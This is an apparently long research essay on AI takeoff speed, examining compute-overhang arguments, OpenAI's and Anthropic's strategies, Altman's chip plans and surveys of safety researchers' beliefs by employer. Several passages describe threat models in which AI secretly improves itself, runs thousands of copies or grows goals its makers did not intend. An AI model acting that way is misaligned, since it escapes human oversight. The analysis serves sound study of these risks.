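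History offers little support for the idea that pauses lead to jumps. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had stalled and then leapt ahead, to learn what might happen if a five-year ban on AI progress ended completely. His one-word summary of the result was "No". In the LessWrong discussion of the study, the closest example was the land speed record, which showed a partial overhang that did not last, in a field where few people were trying very hard.

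A reader of AI Impacts gave a good reason why the absence of overhangs in other technologies may be weak evidence about AI. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so when that research stops, nothing accumulates. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

### Whether early success leaves the supply alone

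The argument's weakest assumption is that the chip supply is much the same whether developers start early or late. Stein-Perlman listed several ways AI progress leads to further progress. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for larger runs, and the promise of still better ones attracts investors. Talented researchers want to work for the leading company. AI tools speed up research, and people who use chatbots generate data for training the next one. He noted that frightening abilities might provoke a backlash, but thought the overall effect was faster progress.

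The same feedback also makes a pause less dangerous than the simple argument suggests, because a pause would slow investment in chips as well as AI research. If demand for AI drives the chip supply, we should expect a smaller overhang after a pause and a faster takeoff after an early start. Both effects weaken OpenAI's case for short timelines.

Events since 2023 fit this mixed picture. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares the recent burst of AI progress to the growth of the World Wide Web in the 1990s, which spread quickly because the computers, modems and networks were already in place. AI companies also had spare computing power to draw on, but by the second quarter of 2026 their surplus had become a shortage.

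Developers did use up much of the overhang, as the argument implied they would, but the chip shortage that was supposed to keep progress slow has not done so. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Progress would presumably be faster still if chips were plentiful, but AI's contribution to research has so far more than made up for the shortage.

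### New overhangs from algorithms and copies

Even if all the chips are busy, a better algorithm can have the same effect as a sudden delivery of new ones. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, used this idea in his reconstruction of OpenAI's thinking, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). If people do a lot of AI research now, he reasoned, they will find most of the easy improvements themselves. Progress will then be limited by computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. If they do little research, an AI somewhat smarter than people could find those improvements and make itself vastly smarter without anyone noticing.

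This version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a pause, but it works only if researchers can find most of the improvements before AI does. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't. They replied to the overhang argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to discover new algorithms and chip designs, and that quite soon afterward there could be a thousand AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people.

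They base their case for large remaining gains on energy use. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body uses about 100 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as a million people's bodies. This suggests that far more efficient thinking machines are physically possible, but it doesn't show that an AI could design one in a few months or that it could run on present chips.

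Their other source of a new overhang requires no discoveries. Training a model takes far more hardware than running it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. One reader of AI Impacts guessed that GPT-4 had needed about 10,000 chips to train and could run on about eight, in which case the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies at once.

The same reader thought that making a model three times larger costs nine times as much to train but only three times as much to run. On those figures, the chips that trained the larger model could run 3,750 copies of it. Spending more on training therefore increases this kind of overhang, and OpenAI's plan of spending early does not remove it. The danger depends on what the copies can do. Thousands of copies of a chatbot would only serve many users, but thousands of copies of a capable AI researcher could cause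 a fast takeoff, unless they all had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that intelligence must grow slowly because its inputs do. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from generation to generation but very quick by the standards of evolution, and other animals had no time to adapt. Progress can therefore be continuous without being slow. We can't infer from this how quickly AI will progress, but it does show that using all the available computing power would not guarantee a takeoff slow enough to manage.

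### The price of an early start

The downside of an early start depends partly on how much of AI's progress comes from chips. Suppose better chips and better algorithms contribute equally, and a six-month halt in AI research stops only the work on algorithms. When research resumes, the better chips let developers quickly recover about three months of progress. The halt therefore gains six months at today's level of AI and loses three months at a higher level. It is worthwhile unless a month at that higher level is worth more than two months now.

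People disagree about how valuable time now is compared with time later. Stein-Perlman thought time was more valuable near the end, when researchers have more powerful models and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. The alignment researchers Alexander talked to in 2023 said existing systems already gave them as much work as they could handle. One told him that arguments for speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

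In an online comment about OpenAI's early years, a researcher, apparently Paul Christiano, recalled that hardware overhang had been a fairly common argument and motivation there. In hindsight, he thought the effect had been real, and he guessed that it had done more good than all the extra direct safety work that slower AI development over the previous five years would have allowed. But he thought speed had done even more harm in other ways, such as by giving the AI safety community less time to grow.

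The compute overhang argument identified a real benefit, and OpenAI may have been right about the direction of the effect, but a decision to build AI faster should take all the downsides into account. Nobody knows how large these effects are, and Christiano's estimate is better informed than most but is still a guess. People at OpenAI were making the argument years before ChatGPT, when the company had little to sell, so Altman did not invent it in 2023 to excuse a profitable product.

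Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument misses the main difficulty. Developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers want. Growing more of them sooner doesn't solve this. Soares has argued that some alignment work has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people can't make up for lost years. If they are right, a slow takeoff that starts in 2027 may be no safer than a faster one that starts in 2040.

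### Altman's plans to make more chips

A company worried about a compute overhang might train large models early, but so might a company that merely wants to sell better products. Someone worried about an overhang should also want the chip supply to grow slowly, or at least shouldn't work to speed it up, while someone who wants more powerful AI as soon as possible should want all the chips they can get.

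In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about raising trillions of dollars to expand the world's capacity to make chips. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips* (2024), which reproduced the report's main points, the aim was to remove limits on OpenAI's growth, including the scarcity of expensive AI chips, and one person familiar with the plans put the figure at $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Fortune (2024) noted that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023 and quoted one investor who called the plan "showmanship".

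Altman's push to build more hardware came only a year after OpenAI had cited the scarcity of computing power as a reason to expect a slower, and therefore safer, takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that the push had exposed the overhang argument as a hollow excuse. Readers of OpenAI's statement made the same complaint, and one asked whether anyone worried about an overhang could have a good reason to speed up chip production.

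The conflict is sharper because a new chip factory takes several years to build, so most of the extra chips would have arrived late in the decade. If AGI came as soon as Altman thought it might, that would have been during takeoff, when he most wanted progress to be slow. Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that computing power growing by 30% a year speeds up research by only about 13% a year, compared with roughly 60% if it triples each year.

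A month later, Altman denied having said that he was raising $7 trillion, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He described a joke he had posted about the figure as a response to misinformation. But he expected computing power to become "the currency of the future" and thought the world should invest heavily in making more of it. He said he would have AI read his email all day if computing power were cheap, but that people might use it only for things like trying to cure cancer if it were expensive.

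In the same interview he again called short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination, and said he wanted to make sure the takeoff was slow. Nobody asked him how that fitted with a huge expansion of the chip supply. So he still held the conclusion of the overhang argument, although he was now arguing against one of its premises.

The computing power that matters for takeoff is the amount a developer could redirect, and a world with ten times as many chips has more of it even if they are all busy. A chip that is answering email can be moved to a training run next week. This is a problem for the best defence of the plan, which is that new chips are not an overhang if people use them straight away. According to that defence, running current models on every new chip stops an unused stock from building up and lets developers find out at each step what a little more computing power does.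 Altman's view that demand for AI is almost unlimited supports the defence, because it suggests that new chips would be used.

By making computing cheaper, a chip plan could also spread the benefits of AI to more people, which was another of OpenAI's stated goals. And if rivals or foreign governments were going to build the factories anyway, OpenAI's restraint would have achieved little. These are reasonable arguments for accepting a larger overhang, but they don't make it smaller.

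OpenAI never announced anything close to $7 trillion, but its later plans were still enormous. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* recounted a build-out, announced by October 2025, with partners including Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle. Late that year, when an interviewer asked about $1.4 trillion in planned spending, Altman replied that the company would spread it over a very long time and that he wished it could go faster. By Fortune's comparison, that is about two and a half times the world's chip sales in 2023. By then OpenAI was trying to expand the supply of computing power rather than first use up a fixed stock.

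### The pace of releases

A company can use up a compute overhang by training the largest possible model, without releasing it. OpenAI gave a separate reason for releasing models, saying that people need time to learn from each one and adapt.

Alexander took that reason seriously. He wrote that it would require a company to release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted to it and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and released GPT-4 in March. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these, and that OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it didn't do years of secret research and then release everything at once.

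His standard is too strict to follow literally, since society still hasn't fully adapted to the internet. But even a weaker version, such as waiting a year, would have ruled out OpenAI's schedule. He compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to follow environmentalists' advice as soon as climate change becomes a real threat, and drilling until then. Meanwhile, the work was shortening the time left for alignment. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, cutting the time available from twenty years to eight, though he thought they had overreacted.

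Alexander also considered a reason for speed unrelated to chips. If the most careful companies have a lead, they might do better to keep it now and use it for safety work just before the dangerous systems arrive. He was sceptical because nobody had kept a lead for long. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months. All of these plans also require companies to slow down when their products are most valuable.

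OpenAI expressed more concern about speed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published within weeks of Altman's statement, than in the footnote about short timelines. The report listed accelerated timelines among the effects of racing that increase the risks to society. OpenAI called this "acceleration risk" and said it was one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited expert forecasters to predict how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect racing. They expected that delaying the release another six months and launching more quietly would reduce racing.

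OpenAI did not wait another six months. It said it had learned from recent experience that quiet launches have limited effect when a model can do something new that is easy to use. Still, a company acting on the belief that shorter timelines are safer would have had no reason to hire forecasters to find out how to avoid shortening them. That section of the report evidently treats accelerating AI as a downside.

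Altman accepted part of the criticism in 2024. AI progress had felt fairly continuous to him, but when Fridman told him that the public still experienced it as a series of leaps, he said OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and that perhaps it should release models even more iteratively. Alexander, however, was asking for longer gaps between releases. Smaller releases make each change easier to absorb, but they do not give people more time. If a company splits a year's progress into twelve monthly releases, society still has to absorb all of it in a year.

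### What the mismatch says about motive

The chip plans are good evidence that the overhang argument did not drive OpenAI's strategy. If it had, Altman would have had to treat a rapid increase in chip production as a serious danger or explain why it wasn't one. He apparently used the argument when it supported building AI soon and ignored it when it was a reason not to build data centres, as one would expect from motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers not to give an argument extra weight just because an AI executive made it.

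The chip plans are much weaker evidence that Altman was lying. He had described the view as one that many people at OpenAI held, and he may have believed it without thinking through what it implied for chips. People often add an argument they hold loosely to a case they already find convincing. Or he may have changed his mind about overhangs and kept the old slogan about short timelines and slow takeoff. Business reasons are enough to explain his interest in chips in any of these cases, so we can't tell from the plans which is right.

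His conduct also doesn't settle whether the argument is sound. A pause that ended suddenly could still create a dangerous jump, even if someone used that risk as an excuse. Stein-Perlman and Christiano took the effect seriously, and neither was trying to justify building chip factories.

The mismatch is weakest as evidence about safety researchers. They did not negotiate with investors in the Emirates, and a chief executive's inconsistency is not evidence that his staff share it. But their response to the chip plans could help show how seriously they took the overhang argument. A safety researcher at OpenAI who had accepted the argument in 2023 had a strong reason to object to the plans in 2024, whereas one who had accepted it mainly because it made the job easier could stay silent. Any objections would mostly have been private, and outsiders don't know how many researchers made them.

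## Whether the beliefs came before the jobs, and whether employees differ from outsiders

The belief should appear after the job if working at an AI company makes people gradualists, and before it if the companies attract gradualists. Writing with a known date is the best evidence of which came first, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. The dispute over GPT-2 was partly about a memory of this kind.

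### Five careers

Five people have argued about takeoff in public for long enough that their views can be set beside their employment.

| Person | Early position | Company employment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Gradual, in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky | None | Still gradual in 2019 |
| Paul Christiano | Wrote in 2014 about AI transforming the economy; made the case for a slow takeoff in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) | OpenAI, 2017 to early 2021 | Still gradual in late 2021 |
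| Rohin Shah | Gradual, in a 2019 interview | None in 2019; joined DeepMind later | Co-wrote its 2025 safety plan, which assumes continuity |
| Adam Gleave | Saw little reason to expect a jump, in a 2019 interview | None at the time | Co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Argued in 2020 that AI could slip out of control before economic growth sped up | OpenAI, 2022 to 2024 | Co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 |

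Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the simplest case because he has never worked for an AI company. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that progress in most fields is incremental and that AI should be no different. He thought intelligence was probably a large collection of fairly narrow tools that people would have to find one by one, and he expected this to take centuries. He also thought a hundred or so people were enough to monitor the problem for now. His gradualism was a reason to do less safety work, so it is not a belief one would expect a safety job to encourage.

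AI Impacts also interviewed Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave that year, when both were doctoral students at Berkeley, and Shah later summarised the conversations for his newsletter. Shah's main reason for optimism was that researchers would see problems in advance and fix them, because nobody wants to build an AI that works against its makers. He thought a gradual takeoff much more likely than a discontinuous one, and admitted that most of his reasons for optimism would be quite weak if he was wrong about that. Gleave saw AI advancing through more computing power, with few fundamental insights, so he had little reason to expect a jump.

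Shah's reasoning is close to OpenAI's 2023 argument about learning from weaker systems, but he gave it four years earlier, when he had no company salary. He then joined DeepMind, so in his case the belief clearly came before the job. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copies a list of staff signatures that still placed him at Google in July 2026. A student might adjust his opinions to suit an employer he hopes to join, but OpenAI didn't publish its preference for a slow takeoff until 2023.

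Christiano's case is less clear than his reputation suggests. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), he expected AI to speed up economic growth at least tenfold. That would raise world growth from about 3% a year to 30% or more, enough to double the economy in about two and a half years. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, from the same year, he suggested that whoever held resources soon after human-level AI arrived might keep the advantage for a very long time. His focus on the whole economy fits a gradual takeoff better than a sudden one, but someone could accept both claims and still expect a sudden takeoff.

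Paul Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and went to OpenAI, according to a podcast interview with him (Filan 2021). In 2018 he published "Takeoff speeds", which calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would bring the fastest growth in history.

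The clearest statement of the gradualist case comes from Christiano's first year or two at OpenAI, so dates alone can't rule out his colleagues' influence on it. Money is a poor explanation, though, since OpenAI had nothing to sell until 2020. He was still on its safety team when AI Impacts interviewed him (Bergal 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). He left in early 2021, largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems, as he said in a public question session that spring (Christiano, *AMA*). Late that year he defended a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky in a long written debate. Former staff can keep shares, so he may still have had a financial interest in OpenAI, but he kept his view after he stopped working with colleagues there every day.

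Kokotajlo is the main example on the other side. He went to OpenAI expecting faster change than most gradualists do, kept that expectation for two years, and gave up shares when he left. In his scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from outperforming the best human programmers to superintelligence in about a year.

Even this example depends on definitions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because reaching AGI soon doesn't imply a discontinuity afterwards. The same report gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 categories, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. By that standard, Kokotajlo and most of the gradualists at the companies expect a moderate takeoff.

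### What five careers can show

Hanson believed in gradual takeoff before any of the three companies existed, and Shah believed in it before he joined one, so the belief did not begin as a by-product of working at them.

The five careers are almost no evidence of how often jobs change minds. Only Christiano, Shah and Kokotajlo joined a company, and none of them is known to have moved from expecting a fast takeoff to expecting a gradual one. If 60% of people who join moved that way, the chance that none of three did would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. So three careers can rule out only the claim that nearly everyone who joins changes their mind this way.

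The sample is also skewed toward people who have written about takeoff for years. They have a public position to defend, which makes them harder to influence than a 25-year-old engineer who has never thought about it. The 2019 interviews have a different bias, because AI Impacts deliberately sought out relatively optimistic researchers. All five interviewees, including Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, expected no sudden jump. The interviews therefore show how closely optimism and gradualism went together, but not how common either was.

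A survey from August 2020 gives some evidence about a larger group of outsiders. It did not go to OpenAI or DeepMind, and 75 researchers at safety and governance organisations answered it. One scenario was a single hostile AI quickly becoming capable of dominating the world, the standard picture of a disastrous fast takeoff. Of those who replied, 69% said they thought this less likely than they had in their first year in the field.

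Some of these researchers may have come to think other disasters more likely without changing their minds about the speed of takeoff. Still, researchers outside the companies, who held no company shares, were moving away from the sudden takeoff scenario before ChatGPT existed. If company staff changed their views in the same way, much of the shift may have come from arguments and events that everyone in the field could see.

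### Risk estimates by employer in 2021

Comparing groups avoids relying on a few famous names. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He wrote to people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Open Philanthropy, and to people who had recently left OpenAI.

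One of his two questions was how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Neither question was about takeoff. He published the answers without names but included employers when people gave them, so anyone can sort the answers by employer.

| Employer | Replies | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
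| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 66–98% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 43% | 35% | 6–50% |
| CHAI or Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 26% | 21% | 2–30% |
| FHI | 10 | 15% | 27% | 10–56% |
| Not given | 16 | 35% | 45% | 3–95% |

One more person, who gave no employer, answered with a range too wide to include in the table. Nobody who replied named DeepMind as their employer.

The highest risk estimate from anyone at OpenAI was 30%, and the lowest from anyone at MIRI was 66%. The typical estimate at FHI, an academic institute, was lower than at OpenAI, so the gap between OpenAI and MIRI doesn't show that OpenAI's staff were unusually relaxed.

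The answers on risk put only loose limits on beliefs about takeoff speed. In 2019 Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long term, at around 90%, which leaves about 10% for catastrophe. He put the chance of doom at 70% if takeoff were discontinuous, though he was far less sure of that figure. Even if a gradual takeoff carried no risk, he could have given a discontinuous one at most about a 14% chance, since 70% of 14% is about 10%. Someone at OpenAI who gave the median answer of 26% and agreed with Shah's 70% could have put the chance of a discontinuous takeoff anywhere up to 37%.

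Seventeen people did not name their employer, and some of them may have been the people who had recently left OpenAI. If those who left were more worried than their former colleagues, the table does not show a difference that is directly relevant to who stays.

In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would put more than a 10% chance on disaster from unsolved technical safety problems. On his nearest equivalent question in 2021, 58% of the technical and strategy researchers who named one of those employers did. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field. He was well placed to know what his colleagues thought and still overestimated their worry, so impressions such as Leo Gao's about typical company staff need checking too.

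### How large a gap the survey could have found

The six people at OpenAI gave an average of 21%, and the 21 people who named another employer gave 42%. A gap of 21 or 22 points sounds large, but six people are very few. Statisticians usually want a test that would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time and would catch a real difference 80% of the time. The smallest gap that such a test could find is roughly

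gap = 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and s is the spread of individual answers around their group's average, about 26 points in this survey. With groups of 6 and 21, the formula gives 2.8 × 26 × 0.46, or about 34 points. The survey could therefore have missed a real difference about 1.5 times as large as the one it found.

More than half of the gap also comes from MIRI's five replies. Without them, the others average 30% and the gap falls to 10 points. The answers then vary less, but the test still couldn't detect a gap smaller than about 25 points.

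If Bensinger had asked the same people a yes-or-no question about whether takeoff would be gradual, a difference between the two groups would have been even harder to detect. With opinion evenly divided overall, the groups would have needed to differ by around 60 points, for example 80% against 20%. A bias strong enough to change which releases a researcher supports could easily have produced a difference a tenth that size.

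### Eight researchers at DeepMind

Some of the best evidence about what a company's safety staff thought comes from 2022, when eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the claims in Yudkowsky's newly published list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI would go disastrously wrong. They published their anonymous comments as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

Yudkowsky claimed that fast gains in capability seem likely and could break many of the properties that safety depends on at the same time. This claim was among the most controversial on the team. One member agreed, writing that once AI is about as capable as people, AI development and the wider world would "probably get very crazy very fast". Two mostly agreed, and one of them added that fast need not mean discontinuous. A fourth doubted that fast gains were likely but accepted that they would break things if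 they came. Elsewhere in the list, one member doubted that AI's abilities would suddenly leap beyond the reach of its safety training.

One commercial laboratory's alignment team listed whether capabilities will increase smoothly among the questions behind its disagreements. So its members did not share a view on takeoff, and some expected events to move very quickly. They mostly seem to have disagreed with Yudkowsky more about abrupt jumps than about speed. DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also distinguished abrupt jumps from speed.

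The eight were a subset of the team, and people willing to rate 43 arguments may not be typical. The larger problem is that there is no comparison group. The person who ran the exercise hoped that other organisations would repeat it, and a few people asked for the template, but apparently nobody repeated it. The same ratings from MIRI, Berkeley and OpenAI would have been a good test of whether employers influence these views.

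### Which outsiders

Later interviewers asked more directly about takeoff speed. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of FAR AI, Gleave's nonprofit. Five worked at the three companies: Alex Turner, Neel Nanda and Noah Siegel at Google DeepMind, Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Richard Ngo at OpenAI.

Four of the 17 thought a "hard takeoff", another name for a fast one, was likely, and one thought it unlikely. McLean reported no position for the other 12, who may not have discussed it. He named three people who stressed that the point when AI can do AI research is a critical threshold. Of these, only Hubinger worked for a company. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, found it highly plausible that the dangerous transition would take less than a month. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy expected it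 to take between several months and a couple of years.

Five answers are too few to show a difference between employers, but in the interviews an Anthropic employee accepted a central premise of the fast-takeoff argument, as did two outsiders. McLean was also unable to recruit anyone from MIRI. One reader of *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that the list was dominated by people from the companies, Open Philanthropy and groups close to them, who tend to be more optimistic. If that is right, many of the outsiders in such samples share the companies' social circle, and some share a funder, so they make a poor control group. Another reader replied that it isn't clear what a representative sample of AI safety would be.

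The best recent comparison gives a different result because it uses different outsiders. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies (here including Meta and xAI), four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other firms.

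Most of the company researchers thought there was a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. The academics were more divided. Several saw major obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs, and as a group they were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company staff therefore took a very fast takeoff more seriously than professors and their students did, although OpenAI's staff had looked like optimists compared with MIRI in 2021.

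These interviews covered whether and how AI would automate research, but not how long takeoff would last. Someone can see how AI would automate research and still expect it to happen slowly. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that people wrongly treat self-improvement as "all or nothing" when the change seemed "much more gradual".

The people interviewed offered the usual explanations for the divide. Some company staff described a selection effect, in which "deep believers" tend to leave academia for industry. One former employee cited better evidence, having watched arguments against rapid progress fail year after year. Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and gain by exaggerating. Academics also described pressure on their own side, where a researcher who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crank. Academic scepticism is therefore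 not a neutral baseline for measuring bias among company staff.

The four former employees had mixed views. If motivated reasoning were strong, people should tend to change their minds after they leave, but four people are too few to show whether they do. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part. They used Claude, an Anthropic product, to sort many of the answers into categories. This probably did little harm, but human readers would have been a better choice because the study included Anthropic staff.

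Larger surveys do not cover takeoff. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports 111 AI professionals' preferences about when people should build AGI, and only about ten of them were safety researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies from AI researchers in mid-2024. People in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, but on most questions the differences were small. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought that AI companies should train only on work whose creators had given explicit permission.

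Most of these firms were not frontier companies, and few of the researchers worked on safety. Even so, the small differences suggest that any differences among safety researchers at frontier companies may also be small. A survey would need about 2,400 people in each group to reliably detect a four-point gap like that one, but McAleese's 2025 count of the whole AI safety field came to only about 1,100 people.

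### A study that could tell the explanations apart

A larger survey would still show beliefs at only one point in time. Suppose researchers estimate the probability that takeoff will last more than two years, and company staff average 60% while outsiders average 40%. Three different histories could produce those averages.

| What happened | Hired: before the job | Hired: two years later | Not hired: at the start | Not hired: two years later |
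|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hired gradualists | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| The job changed people | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Companies hired gradualists, and public news moved everyone | 50% | 60% | 30% | 40% |

A survey taken at the end shows the same 20-point gap in every row. The effect of the job is the change among people who were hired minus the change among similar people who were not, which is 20 points in the second row and zero in the others.

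A useful study has to begin before people take the job. Researchers would ask people applying for safety jobs for their forecasts, then ask them the same questions every year, whether or not the companies hired them and even if they later left. The public resignations of 2026 show what a few unhappy former employees think, but this study would also include people who left quietly for ordinary reasons, such as a better commute.

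A study comparing rejected applicants with those hired needs the two groups to be similar. Applicants who narrowly missed an offer are probably the best match for those who narrowly received one. The study should also include people who declined offers, but as a separate group, since their views on takeoff may be among their reasons for declining.

The question has to be about time, because people mean different things by "slow" and "gradual". It could be how many months will pass between AI that can do all the work of AI researchers and AI far beyond people at every kind of mental work. Each person should give a median and a long estimate that they think has only a 10% chance of being too short. Both matter because two people with the same median might prepare for very different futures if their long estimates differ. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats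 a 36-month takeoff as a slow case, and the forecasts it draws on, from Kokotajlo's group, have medians of 9 to 18 months but long estimates of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Following the same people over time also requires fewer participants, so even a small field can supply enough of them. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points across people, and the correlation between answers given two years apart is 0.8. Changes in people's answers would then have a standard deviation of only about 16 points. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 40 people in each group, while a one-off survey would need nearly 100 in each group to detect a gap of the same size.

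If working at an AI company does change employees' beliefs, the cause could be better evidence rather than pay or colleagues. Some outsiders see that evidence too, as METR's staff did when they studied Anthropic's internal data. If such reviewers change their views as much as new employees who see similar material, the evidence is the more likely cause. If employees' views keep changing and the reviewers' don't, the job matters in some other way. Comparing staff who have pledged most of their shares to charity with staff who have kept them would help separate the influence of money from that of colleagues, though people who make such pledges also differ in other ways.

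To find out whether people hide their views, the researchers could randomly split a team in half, then ask one half for anonymous answers and the other half for answers they are willing to sign.

Most of this research could start without the companies' help. Programmes such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains safety researchers, send people to AI companies, nonprofits and universities. They could ask each new group of fellows about their views on takeoff, then ask again every year wherever the fellows go. This would not capture the earlier views of the companies' founders and existing employees, for which the only record is whatever they happened to write down.

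## How company positions changed as AI began to speed up AI research

No study has followed researchers into jobs at AI companies to see how their views changed, but 2026 offers a rough substitute. The companies still made their money by releasing models, while their own data increasingly suggested faster progress. If the belief in gradual takeoff came from wanting to release models, the companies and their staff should have played down the new data. If it came from evidence, they should have become more worried about a fast takeoff, even when admitting it was bad for business.

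The test is imperfect because by 2026 a company could also profit from the opposite belief, by telling investors its AI would soon improve itself. A warning about fast progress is therefore weak evidence of what people at the company think. Decisions that sacrifice sales or computing time are better evidence. A company might also change its forecast but keep releasing models much as before, giving new reasons for doing so.

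### Anthropic asks for a brake

In early May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 4 June, he and Marina Favaro published the essay containing Anthropic's figures on AI-written code. It ended with Anthropic's proposal that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could catch up.

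Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they thought unlikely. AI might do most of the work of developing AI while people still chose the direction, which they thought the evidence supported. Or AI might build its own successors, at a pace limited only by the supply of computing power and the discovery of better methods. The last two worried them more because both would leave much less time to prepare.

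Anthropic said a pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each to verify that the others had stopped. Under those conditions, it expected that it would slow down or pause too. It admitted that verification would be hard, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The essay left open what should trigger a pause and who should decide when to end it.

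A promise with these conditions is unlikely to restrict a company much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four rivals each have a 60% chance of agreeing and that there is a 50% chance that anyone can build a reliable system of inspection. Anthropic would then have about a 6% chance of having to keep its promise. A company could therefore make the promise sincerely and still expect never to have to act on it.

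Four months earlier, in February, Anthropic had scrapped its commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". The company called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions.

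Kaplan may be right, but the same objection applied when Anthropic made the original promise. By 2026 the company had far more to lose by stopping. Its forecasts became more alarming in the same months that it weakened its commitments, so commercial pressure explains its decisions about its own training better than evidence does.

### Why a warning can be good for business

Critics immediately noticed the timing of the June essay. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, a week after raising $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The essay's call for a possible pause came three days later, and on 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

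Warning about self-improving AI can also help a company attract investors. The same figure that alarms a regulator, such as engineers merging eight times as much code, is a sign to an investor that the company is ahead. Investors were looking for such signs. According to the article *RSI Is the New AGI*, the analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large seed funding rounds had gone to start-ups focused on recursive self-improvement.

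A coordinated pause would also tend to preserve the leading company's advantage, and any accompanying rules could make it harder for new companies to catch up. The analyst Holger Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition in place or slow its rivals while it kept working. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators, which the company denied. Sam Altman, the head of its competitor OpenAI, had called its approach "fear-based marketing".

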